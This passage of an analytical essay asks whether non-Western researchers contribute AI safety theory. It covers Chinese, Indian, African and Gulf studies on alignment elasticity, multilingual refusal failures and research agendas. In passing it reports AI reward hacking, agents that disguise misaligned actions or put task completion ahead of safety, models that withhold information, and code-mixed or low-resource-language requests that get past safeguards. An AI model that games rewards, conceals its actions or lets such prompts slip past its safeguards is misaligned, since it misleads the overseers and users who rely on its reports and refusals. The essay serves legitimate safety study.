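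Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring copies. The differences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and without error bars the smallest could easily be due to chance. The two directions also use different texts. If the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, imitating them would give a lower loss even without a pull towards pre-training.

The second experiment tested what Ji and colleagues call rebound. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Google's Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, which were either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad examples of the same kind. Models that had seen more good examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models that had seen fewer. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The higher starting scores might explain why the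 drop was faster, but they can't explain why those models ended up lower.

Rebound was stronger in larger models, across versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger after more pre-training. The group tested this on copies of TinyLlama, a small model from a university in Singapore, that its developers had saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. In further tests on film reviews, the effect appeared with a different fine-tuning method and in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters.

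Elasticity also appeared when the group trained the model on the bad examples first and the good ones second. It may therefore have little to do with safety in particular, and a model might lose bad behaviors as easily as good ones.

The bad examples in these experiments teach bad behaviour directly, so a lower score could mean that the model has learned something new rather than returned to its pre-trained behaviour. A cleaner test would fine-tune a safe model on unrelated text, such as recipes, and measure whether its answers moved towards those of the original pre-trained model. The earlier findings about harmless examples suggest that they might. Ji and colleagues note that they haven't verified the Pareto assumption, and that cost kept them from following models through all of pre-training and alignment.

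The Peking group appear to be co-creators. They took the problem and the link between prediction and compression from an international literature, but the explanation was their own. They also clearly controlled the design, since all ten authors list Peking University as their institution and one of the datasets, BeaverTails, came from an earlier project involving some of the same researchers.

It is harder to establish whether other researchers have used the paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main international society for research on language processing, gave it one of its best-paper awards in 2025. The award shows that reviewers in the wider field valued the paper, but it doesn't show that anyone has built on it. Better evidence would be a foreign laboratory that measured whether forgetting scales with the sizes of the datasets, used elasticity to design sturdier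 safety training, or disputed the theorem.

The project is also evidence against a strong form of the argument from access, because Ji and colleagues offered a general explanation of a safety failure without access to the internals of any closed model. They could even study copies of TinyLlama saved partway through pre-training, which usually only a developer's staff can see. But they needed enough computing power to fine-tune many models, which a poorer university might not have.

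### Chinese frameworks for more capable systems

Yang, Lu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also builds its own models, proposed the "AI-45° Law" in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They argue that safety should keep pace with capability, so that AI development follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. In their view, capability has advanced faster than safety.

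They also arrange safety methods on a three-level ladder, inspired by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Methods at the bottom, such as fine-tuning, bring a model's behaviour roughly into line with human values. Methods in the middle let people inspect a system and intervene in what it does. At the top, a system would examine and correct its own reasoning.

The word "law" is misleading, because this is a recommendation about what developers should do, not an observed regularity. The angle also depends on how one measures capability and safety. If both rise from 20 to 40 points, development follows a 45-degree line. If the safety scores are halved, the same improvement reads as 10 to 20, and the angle falls to about 27 degrees. Until somebody justifies a common scale, developers can't use the law to judge whether a particular model is safe enough. The ladder is more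 useful as theory, because critics can dispute its claims about which methods depend on which others.

The proposal has had some effect in the laboratory that produced it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes the laboratory's AI45 initiative, which covers interpretability, the safety of robots and the safety of AI used in science. A framework that organises work in its own laboratory isn't yet co-creation in the sense used here, which would require researchers elsewhere to use the framework to classify or choose their methods.

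Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told the *People's Daily* in January 2026 that current safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI, and that countries should slow the race towards it (Colville, 2026, *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*). Zeng and his colleagues had set out an alternative in *Redefining Superalignment* (2025). "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling systems much more intelligent than people. One approach OpenAI had explored was to use weaker systems to supervise stronger ones.

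Zeng and his colleagues argue that outside supervision won't be enough. They want people to keep the final decision, but they also want AI systems to develop a kind of self-awareness and empathy that would lead them to work out what people need and to care about it. They call this "co-alignment" because human values would also change as people and AI learned to live together.

This changes the usual definition of alignment, which treats human intentions as fixed and measures the AI against them. Suppose that 60% of people approve of an AI system's decisions this year and 90% approve in ten years, although the system hasn't changed. People may have grown wiser, or the system may have persuaded them. A theory of co-alignment needs a way to tell these cases apart, or a manipulative system could count as a success. The call for empathy is also far from a design that engineers could build and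 test.

*Redefining Superalignment* is an answer from Beijing to a question that came from California, so it is a counterexample to the idea that Chinese researchers only apply imported concepts. Whether Zeng and his colleagues are co-creators depends on whether superalignment researchers elsewhere adopt the two-way definition or argue against it.

Chinese companies occasionally make theoretical claims too. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward AI agents that write software. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team concluded that training for long enough with an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in a measure of success.

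This is plausible because an agent with a 0.1% chance of finding a loophole in each attempt has a 63% chance of finding one in 1,000 attempts and a better than 99.99% chance in 10,000. Once it finds one, training rewards it for using the loophole, so it does so more often. "Unavoidable" is too strong if the developers find and close the loopholes first, but the claim is general and other researchers can test it. The concept is older and Western. Colville traces the best-known example to OpenAI in 2016, when an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets instead of finishing the race.

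Researchers in the main centres also use Chinese models as test cases. Colville describes a January 2026 paper by researchers from Berkeley and Google DeepMind, who tested Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as examples of models that conceal information. Researchers who study deception usually have to train a model to lie, but these two already withheld information on politically censored subjects, which made them more natural test cases. China supplied the models and researchers elsewhere supplied the explanation, an arrangement that resembles Hountondji's account of colonial science, except that China also has the laboratories to study its own models.

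### Ubuntu, preferences and where a theory comes from

The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi draws on Ubuntu, a southern African ethics in which someone becomes a person through relations with other people. His *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) argues as follows:

1. The development of AI has relied on a Western idea that rationality is what makes someone a person.
2. That idea has a history of excluding people whom the powerful judged less rational, including women and colonised peoples.
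3. AI systems learn from the societies that this produced, and their apparent rationality makes it harder to notice that they repeat old exclusions.
4. Ubuntu offers a better standard, by which one judges a system by what it does to relations between people.

A bank's lending model might accurately predict whether each applicant will repay. But if it turns down nearly everyone in one district, shops there close, and neighbours who used to lend to each other can no longer afford to. Unlike an evaluation based on individual accuracy, one based on Ubuntu would count this as a failure of the system.

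One objection is that relational ethics also exists in the West, for instance in feminist philosophy, so nobody needs Ubuntu to reach this conclusion. That doesn't make Mhlambi's argument wrong, and the conclusion may be more credible if several traditions reached it independently. A harder objection is that good relations and individual rights can conflict. If a village wants access to everyone's medical data to stop an epidemic and some villagers refuse, a relational theory needs a way to decide when to respect their refusal.

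Mhlambi published this paper at Harvard, so it counts as American if papers are classified by where their authors work. That method misses the African roots of its question and central concept. The paper also fits Alatas's highest level of independence, in which scholars apply a non-Western theory outside the region it came from. It makes a general claim about why AI systems do harm, which makes it a safety theory under a broad definition, but it would count as ethics if safety means only the control of advanced systems.

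In *Ethics for the majority world* (2022), Paola Ricaurte of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico describes the dominant form of AI as a source of large-scale violence. In her account, the violence begins with taking data from people, continues through algorithms that govern them, and ends in automated decisions for which nobody accepts responsibility. If a welfare system wrongly cuts off a family, for example, the ministry can blame the software and the software company can blame the data. This Latin American theory explains why harm persists even when everyone involved knows about it. It gives much less guidance on models that fail for technical reasons.

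African institutions have also produced theory closer to technical AI safety. Ireri and colleagues argue that African conditions reveal universal failures instead of creating specifically African ones, which is a general claim about misalignment. Their question came from their own region, and most of them worked there. They also propose measuring economic catastrophe as a share of GDP. If that proposal spread, it would be easy to trace, because a company that adopted it would have to change the threshold in its safety policy.

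*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi Xuan and three colleagues, rejects the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences. On the usual view, a utility function can represent what a person wants by giving every outcome a number, and an ideal assistant picks the action with the highest expected number. For a whole society, one would combine everyone's preferences.

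The authors reply that preferences don't capture everything people value, and that a rational person need not have a complete ranking. Suppose someone can't choose between a career as a nurse and one as a musician. If the two had equal value to her, an extra $100 a year for nursing would make her choose nursing, but she may still be unable to choose. A utility function can't describe this, because it would have to give the two careers either equal or unequal numbers.

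Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A medical assistant would follow the norms of good medical assistance, even if a patient preferred to hear that smoking was harmless. This avoids a single ranking of everything, but it doesn't specify who takes part in the negotiation or what happens if they disagree.

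The four authors worked at American and British universities when they wrote *Beyond Preferences*, and Tan has since moved to Singapore. Counting papers by affiliation credits this one to the United States and Britain, and would credit Tan's next paper to Singapore even if it developed the same idea. The move is therefore good evidence that Singapore can attract theorists, but weak evidence that it has produced this theory. The evidence will be stronger if a group forms there and asks its own questions about roles and norms.

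These works are a selection, so they can't show how common such theories are. Countries without an example here, such as Japan, South Korea and India, may also have them. The works suggest that a theory's ideas often originate outside the place where it is developed. The Peking group worked in China with mostly international concepts, while Mhlambi worked in the United States with an African one.

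### The volume and direction of Chinese research

China is the only country outside the West with such a detailed ongoing survey of its safety research. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier model safety, a much narrower subject than ETO's national totals cover. Its spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them.

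The number has since grown quickly. Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April count is nearly four times the 2024 average. A conference deadline may bring many papers out in a single month, but an increase this large is unlikely to be only noise. Concordia announced a new edition of the survey, with an interactive website, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* on 14 July 2026.

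Most of the subjects Concordia highlights are methods and tests. In 2024 they included unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge) and the misuse of AI in biology and chemistry. Researchers were also testing models for signs of "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". The headline of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) mentioned papers on superalignment, so interest in much more capable systems extends beyond Zeng's group.

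By spring 2026 the emphasis had moved towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese papers on how agents fail. In these papers, some agents put finishing a task ahead of safety, and some disguised misaligned actions as legitimate ones.

A list of failures like this is close to theory, and becomes theory when someone explains why the failures belong together. For example, agents may disguise their actions because training punished visible rule-breaking and rewarded finished tasks. If so, agents trained under stricter monitoring, but with the same rewards, should hide more. A laboratory in any country could test that prediction, and if it held up, the Chinese catalogue would have led to a new explanation.

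Formal theory is probably rare in China, as it is elsewhere. Agent foundations makes up 1.2% of safety papers at the main conferences. If its share of Concordia's papers were the same, a month with 57 papers would include less than one on average, so finding none would be only weak evidence that China lacks such work.

Chinese safety research is fairly concentrated. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database, and argues that dependence on the state affects which ideas survive. In the West, a young researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on a question that no government or leading company thinks important. China has few such places, and its state-backed institutes are more hierarchical and give more weight to formal credentials.

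This would hurt theory more than testing, because new problems often look unimportant at first. But Vapnik and Chervonenkis developed their theory at a Soviet state institute, so state employment doesn't always prevent this kind of work. A Chinese university might give researchers the same time and protection.

### Safety as compliance

China's best-resourced AI researchers work in its companies, and some observers doubt that these companies do much safety research. After the 2026 Shanghai conference, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in an account with colleagues that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. His contacts close to the regulators understood safety mainly as security and control of information. The companies largely did not prioritize the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI, though some safety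 institutes were paying it more attention.

Part of the difference comes from the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, which has more often referred to public safety and social stability, as Paul Triolo explains in the same account. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. A company can therefore have a large safety department that mostly checks whether a chatbot avoids forbidden political subjects.

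A compliance team checks whether a model passes a given list of tests. Once it passes, the team has no reason to ask the theoretical questions of why it passed and whether it would still pass after more fine-tuning. Such a team could miss elasticity, because a model might meet every requirement on the day of its release and lose its safeguards a week later, after a customer trained it on new data.

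Published test results partly support the criticism. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that only 31 had their own published safety results, and only nine had them at or before launch. The companies may have run tests in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The count also includes minor releases, for which even a careful company might not publish a separate safety report. The review shows that these companies disclose little, which makes their work hard for outsiders to build on, but it doesn't show how much safety research they do.

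Triolo drew a more favourable conclusion from the same conference. He thinks China's safety community has developed considerably since 2025, and he describes a division of labour within it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds technical tools for evaluating advanced models and treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. In Beijing, Tsinghua University and Zeng's institute work on conceptual questions, including which risks matter and why. Zeng's group now also studies catastrophic and existential risks.

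The two accounts are compatible, because Graylin is mostly describing companies and Triolo is mostly describing universities and state-backed institutes. All the Chinese theory discussed above came from the second group, except for the Qwen team's claim about reward hacking, which shows that companies can produce theory too. A company that trains agents has a commercial reason to understand reward hacking, since an agent that cheats on its tests writes bad software. Concordia's newsletter reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that DeepSeek was working on the same problem.

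If Graylin is right, Chinese companies will mostly produce theory about problems where making a model safer also makes it a better product. They have less reason to study loss of control, because they gain little from explaining a failure that has not yet harmed them. Universities can study some of these questions with open-weight models, but they lack the companies' training records, which matter most to a theory of how dangerous behaviour begins.

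## Experiments across languages and cultures

Supporters of non-Western safety research often see testing in local languages as its natural advantage. These tests produce data, but someone has to explain the failures they reveal before the results can lead to theory.

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) summarise four studies by their own group, based mainly at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, and conclude that safety work done in English often fails to carry over to other languages. In one study, the group looked for the small set of model components most responsible for harmful replies in each of ten languages. Adjusting only these, about 3% of the model's parameters, improved safety in all ten. In another, models scored as safe on standard toxicity measures, but local annotators judged some of their replies insensitive or harmful.

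The other two studies concern factual corrections and requests that mix two languages.

### Corrections that stay in English

When a country gets a new prime minister, a developer can edit the few parameters that store the old name instead of retraining the whole model. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024) tested whether making such edits in English also changes a model's answers in seven other languages. They took about 550 edits from each of two standard collections and translated them with Google Translate. They edited the models with ROME, which changes one layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several.

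These are the percentages of edits that the models repeated correctly in the first collection, with ROME before MEMIT:

| Language of the question | Model | Edit made in the same language | Edit made in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Mistral | 83 / 73 | 50 / 54 |
| Spanish | Mistral | 81 / 78 | 57 / 56 |
| Italian | Mistral | 86 / 80 | 47 / 44 |
| French | Mistral | 83 / 79 | 49 / 51 |
| Hindi | OpenHathi | 2 / 45 | 56 / 2 |
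| Tamil | Tamil-LLaMA | 12 / 48 | 0 / 1 |
| Kannada | Kan-LLaMA | 21 / 14 | 1 / 0 |

Edits made in English worked less well than edits made in the local language for all four European languages, and they almost never carried over to Tamil or Kannada. For Hindi, English edits worked far better than Hindi ones with ROME but far worse with MEMIT. The three Indian languages were also tested on different, specialised models, so the table can't separate the effect of the language from that of the model.

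The group then merged the three Indian models into one. With MEMIT, 95% of English edits worked when tested in English, but almost none worked in Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Edits made in those three languages worked at most 7% of the time, even when tested in the same language. The merged model apparently could hardly learn or express new facts in these languages, which is a separate problem from failing to transfer facts between languages.

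*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that three models gave harmful replies more often when requests mixed English with another language. The 2026 summary quotes only the largest of the three increases, which was for the smallest model.

This study also offers an explanation for the safety failures. The researchers ranked the words of each request by their influence on the reply and scored each word as one divided by its rank. A word that signals danger would drop from 1 to 0.25 if it fell from first place to fourth. They found such drops in mixed-language requests and called the pattern saliency drift. According to the 2026 summary, restoring the lost influence recovered about 80% of the lost safety. This suggests that the drift helped to cause the failures, and it is better evidence than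 the drops alone.

### Joint tests by safety institutes

Before the exercise in which Kenya's institute built its own test tasks, the international network of AI safety institutes ran a larger test of safeguards in ten languages, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the annotation guide and analysed the results, so it had much of the authority over the framework that Kenya lacked.

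The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Of these, 48 came from a Japanese research institute and the rest from Meta and the industry group MLCommons. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts and used them to test two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another model rated the replies, and human annotators checked the ratings.

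On average, the annotators found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but on privacy the best non-English language scored higher than English, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

The machine judge's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. These errors are as large as the gaps between languages, so a study that relies on a machine judge alone could find a gap that isn't there or miss a real one. The human verdicts are also uncertain, since most languages had few annotators and the results come from a single run.

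Translation caused subtler problems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". Canada's institute, which judged the Cantonese replies by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was no longer a request for anything illegal. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no", which would sound impolite, so annotators had to decide whether an indirect reply counted as a refusal.

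Vij and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods, and it did not try to explain why safeguards weaken. Singapore collected more material of this kind through a challenge in late 2024. Over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for bias in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*.

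### How a failed safeguard can lead to theory

The hypothetical university with the translated test set arrived at a theory by testing two explanations for its model's missing refusals. Real studies have to weigh at least four, each of which predicts something different:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The test was badly translated | The gap closes when fluent speakers correct the prompts |
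| The model had too little safety training in the language | Adding such training closes the gap, while more English training does not |
| The model represents harm separately in each language | A signal of harm found in English does not pick out harmful requests in the other language |
| The model recognises harm but does not act on it | The English signal does pick them out, and strengthening it brings refusals back |

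Some of these explanations can be true together, since missing training could cause the faults described in the last two.

A model turns each request into a long list of numbers. To find a signal of harm, researchers average the lists for harmful requests and for harmless ones separately, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and they score each request by how far it lies along that direction.

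Suppose harmless requests in English score about 0, harmful ones score about 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. In another language, harmless requests score about −4 and harmful ones about 4. The score still separates the two kinds perfectly, but the model refuses nothing because no request scores above 6. If the model instead represented harm separately in that language, harmful and harmless requests would get similar scores.

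### Tests between the explanations

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from LMU Munich, covered 14 languages and found that a refusal signal taken from one well-protected language could be used to change refusals in the others. Models therefore seem to use the same mechanism to refuse requests in different languages. The researchers attributed the weaker safeguards outside English to models separating harmful from harmless requests poorly in those languages.

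Their own figures don't fully fit this explanation. In two of the three models, separation was better in the language with by far the weakest safeguards than in German, in which the models usually refused.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, tested the Munich explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended the Munich dataset to 23 languages and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most online text, but 43.9% in the six with the least. In those six, they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests.

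The signal of harm from the ten well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages. In most of these other languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower than they did in the well-resourced languages, much as in the invented example.

Aziz and colleagues then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language to decide when to strengthen the signal. Without any retraining, the average refusal rate for harmful requests in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose only to 12.7%. The models must already have contained usable information about harm in these languages. Bad translation of the tests can't be the main problem, because garbled harmful and harmless prompts would have been hard to tell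 apart.

The paper's title claims more than this. A lower score is itself a difference in representation, and the remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, nearly all were harmful requests that the added classifier had missed. In Qwen, about two-thirds were requests that the classifier had caught but the model answered even after the signal was strengthened.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking inside Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model built for Indian languages. Both list a company called Gödel Machines as an affiliation, and Mahajan also lists the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. Halfway through the model's layers, its internal signals of harm in English and five Indian languages pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical.

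Sarvam-30B passes each word through a few of its 128 specialised parts, called experts. The languages diverged in the later layers: of the ten experts most closely linked to harm, English shared five to seven with each Indian language halfway through the model, but at most two in the last layer. The model seems to detect harm in a shared way but turn it into a refusal differently between languages. Strengthening the signal at every step of writing made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Kompella and Mahajan found a similar organisation in a second model, but did not repeat this experiment on it.

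The same fault may appear in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *ACTR* (2026) notes that such models can reason safely in another language and still give an answer that doesn't match their reasoning.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Seven of the 15 authors list African institutions, including Makerere University in Uganda and Bayero University in Nigeria. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, using prompts that native speakers had corrected and adapted to local culture. They measured how much of the shift between harmless and harmful requests in English also appeared in each language. The share was under 10% in nearly every case, and they concluded that models represent safety mostly language by language.

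A small shift in a model's score can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If harmful requests move the score by 10 units in English and 1 unit in Twi, the Twi shift is 10% of the English one. But if scores for individual Twi requests typically vary by only 0.2 units, a 1-unit shift is enough to separate the two kinds almost perfectly. Both research groups could then be right about what they measured.

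This leaves part of the dispute open, because in half of the combinations Oppong and colleagues report, the shift ran slightly in the wrong direction. One of these was Amharic in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues found that the scores still separated the requests. The groups used different prompts, examined different layers and took their signals from different sets of languages. Oppong and colleagues also didn't test what the models answered, or whether strengthening the signal would restore refusals. Running both measurements on the same prompts and layers would be an easy way to find out who is right.

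Rewriting the prompts to suit local culture made little difference. The shifts for literal and localised prompts had a similarity of at least 0.95, so the language itself seems to matter much more than the local phrasing. However, the localised prompts mostly expressed familiar harms in local terms, so the result provides little evidence about acts that only one culture considers harmful.

Ivanova (2026), at LMU Munich, revisited the question in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, using Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Safeguards were much weaker in Bashkir and Tajik even though she had checked the translations by hand, which is further evidence that translation errors are not the cause. Signals from English and Belarusian affected refusals in other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect in any language. Ivanova concludes that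 languages share the refusal mechanism to varying degrees. She tested only one model, and Belarusian may have benefited from its closeness to Russian.

A lack of safety training in other languages probably also explains part of the gap. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), a paper from Warsaw and London, describes controlled experiments covering 12 European languages in which models were trained to refuse harmful requests. Training only in English wasn't enough to make the models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm, but multilingual training helped. The results don't show whether this training taught the models to recognise harm or to act on harm they already recognised.

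### General theory or local cases

These results arguably revise general accounts of alignment. Earlier work, mostly in English, treated refusal as the product of a single internal signal. The studies from Abu Dhabi and India suggest that a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it, and that this explains many failures in practice. The same failure could occur with any input that a model's initial training covered well but its safety training neglected, such as an unusual file format or old-fashioned English.

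Safety failures also occur in the languages of wealthier countries. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents in 16 languages, reports that safety measures worsened its index of harmful group behaviour in eight of them, including French, Dutch, Japanese and Chinese. It calls the assumption that safety in English transfers to other languages "empirically refuted". That is fair if the assumption is that safety always transfers, but most of it did transfer in the institutes' joint exercise.

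A less favourable interpretation is that this field mainly gives non-Western researchers local cases to work on. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee advise researchers in the Global South to test models locally, make adjustments that need few resources, collect communities' judgements and check whether corrections reach local languages. This work is useful, but it is mostly adaptation rather than theory, which fits the division of labour that theorists of academic dependency describe. Even the Abu Dhabi group started from a German dataset of translated English prompts. The idea that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately was not new either, since both the Munich group and Kompella and Mahajan credit it to a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues.

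A region that offers only translation and annotation can also lose that role to emigrants who speak its languages, or to better translation software. Canada's institute handled Cantonese in the joint exercise, and a researcher in Munich checked the Bashkir and Tajik.

The less flattering reading fits the joint exercise and the advice to Global South researchers quite well, but not the work from Abu Dhabi. Aziz and colleagues chose their own question, disputed an explanation from a leading European group, and offered a general alternative that others can test. Their paper dates from June 2026, so it is too early to know whether they will become co-creators. One sign would be researchers who study failures in English starting to use the Abu Dhabi method to check whether the model had recognised the danger.

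## Agenda documents and who writes them

The Abu Dhabi group chose its own question, but many researchers work on problems that a funder, government or conference has already called a priority. The people who write these lists of priorities can influence a field without publishing any results in it.

Suppose a fund awards 50 grants of $200,000 a year and considers only projects that fit a published list of topics. A researcher in Kampala writes an excellent paper on how safety guarantees weaken when human oversight is intermittent. She has added one result to the field, but if her topic isn't on the list, the fund won't pay anyone to follow it up. If a committee member adds the topic, it might attract five of the grants, or $1 million a year, even if the member has never written about it.

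Publication counts don't measure the influence of research agendas, and ETO's counts normally exclude the agendas themselves. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that leading companies and research institutions give their home countries a dominant voice in AI's direction, including its ethical principles and technical standards, and that this sidelines other regions' priorities. Their argument concerns AI governance in general, so testing whether it holds for safety research requires looking at particular research agendas.

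Supplying questions that others take up is therefore one way to become a co-creator.

### How the Singapore Consensus came about

In May 2026 Singapore hosted more than 100 people from 13 countries to discuss which technical safety problems researchers should work on. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It updates *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), which followed a similar meeting in April 2025 with participants from 11 countries.

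The writers combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* with other published agendas. They sent the draft to a steering committee and everyone at the meeting, then revised it over several rounds of comments to reflect points of broad agreement. This procedure favours problems that most participants already recognise. If only three of 100 participants know a problem from experience, they have to persuade dozens of others before it counts as a point of broad agreement.

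Song and colleagues started mostly from Western material. Besides the *International AI Safety Report*, they name agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British safety institute, among others. Their list also includes what seems to be an alignment survey from Peking University.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the host described the 2025 meeting as a way to bring together the best minds from different regions. A short web notice from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), called the first edition of the consensus a "living document" and invited researchers worldwide to comment. But the organisers of such a meeting decide whom to invite, and a guest can raise a neglected problem more easily than someone who sends in a comment.

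The 2026 edition made several changes:

- It has a new main part on societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prepare for AI failures and misuse and to respond to them. In 2025 this was a subsection of the part on controlling AI systems.
- It gives more weight to open-weight models, which it estimates are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.
- It asks for tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it, and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.
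- It adds a note for policymakers on seven areas, among them cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and loss of control.
- A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Another is interruptibility, a practical relative of corrigibility.

### Counting the names

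Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list 120 people by institution. In the table below, staff of Chinese companies count under China wherever they work, and two people appear under both writers and secretariat.

| Role in 2026 | Singapore | China | India | Africa | Latin America | Elsewhere or unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Writers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
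| Secretariat | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Other contributors | 21 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 94 |

Eight of the 14 steering committee members work at institutions in Singapore or China. The equivalent committee in 2025 had eight members, three of them at institutions in those countries. All eight stayed on, and five of the six new members are also from institutions there.

Drafting matters too, because a committee mostly reacts to the text it is given. The three lead writers are Stephen Casper at Harvard, Sören Mindermann at Cambridge and Oskar Galeev at Concordia AI in Beijing. In 2025 none of the five writing coordinators worked at a Chinese organisation, so Chinese institutions have gained a role in the drafting as well as more seats on the committee.

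The two contributors from Indian organisations are Abhishek Aggarwal, of the electronics and IT ministry, and Urvashi Aneja, of the research group Digital Futures Lab. Stephanie Kasaon, of Action Lab, is the only contributor from an African organisation. No one lists a Latin American organisation. The 2025 edition had one contributor with a post in Chile and none from Indian or African organisations. With so few people involved, these changes could easily depend on who was free to travel that week.

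India and Africa together account for three of the 120 people, while the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, accounts for seven. In their discussion of AI's effects on society, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues ask researchers to consider under-represented people, including an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI. Few of the people who chose the priorities work where most of those 6.8 billion live.

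### Which priorities came from participants outside the West

One can reasonably argue that a priority came from a particular participant if it appears in that person's earlier work, the agenda cites that work, and the agenda's previous edition did not include the priority.

Testing safety across languages comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The 2026 section on evaluations calls for benchmarks that cover many languages, while the corresponding 2025 section does not mention languages. The 2026 section cites a 2024 paper by Deng and colleagues that appears to study how users can get around safeguards in other languages. Zhang Wenxuan, now at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, co-wrote that paper and is a listed contributor to the Consensus. However, researchers in several countries were working on the same problem by 2024, and the priority is one line in a list of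 four.

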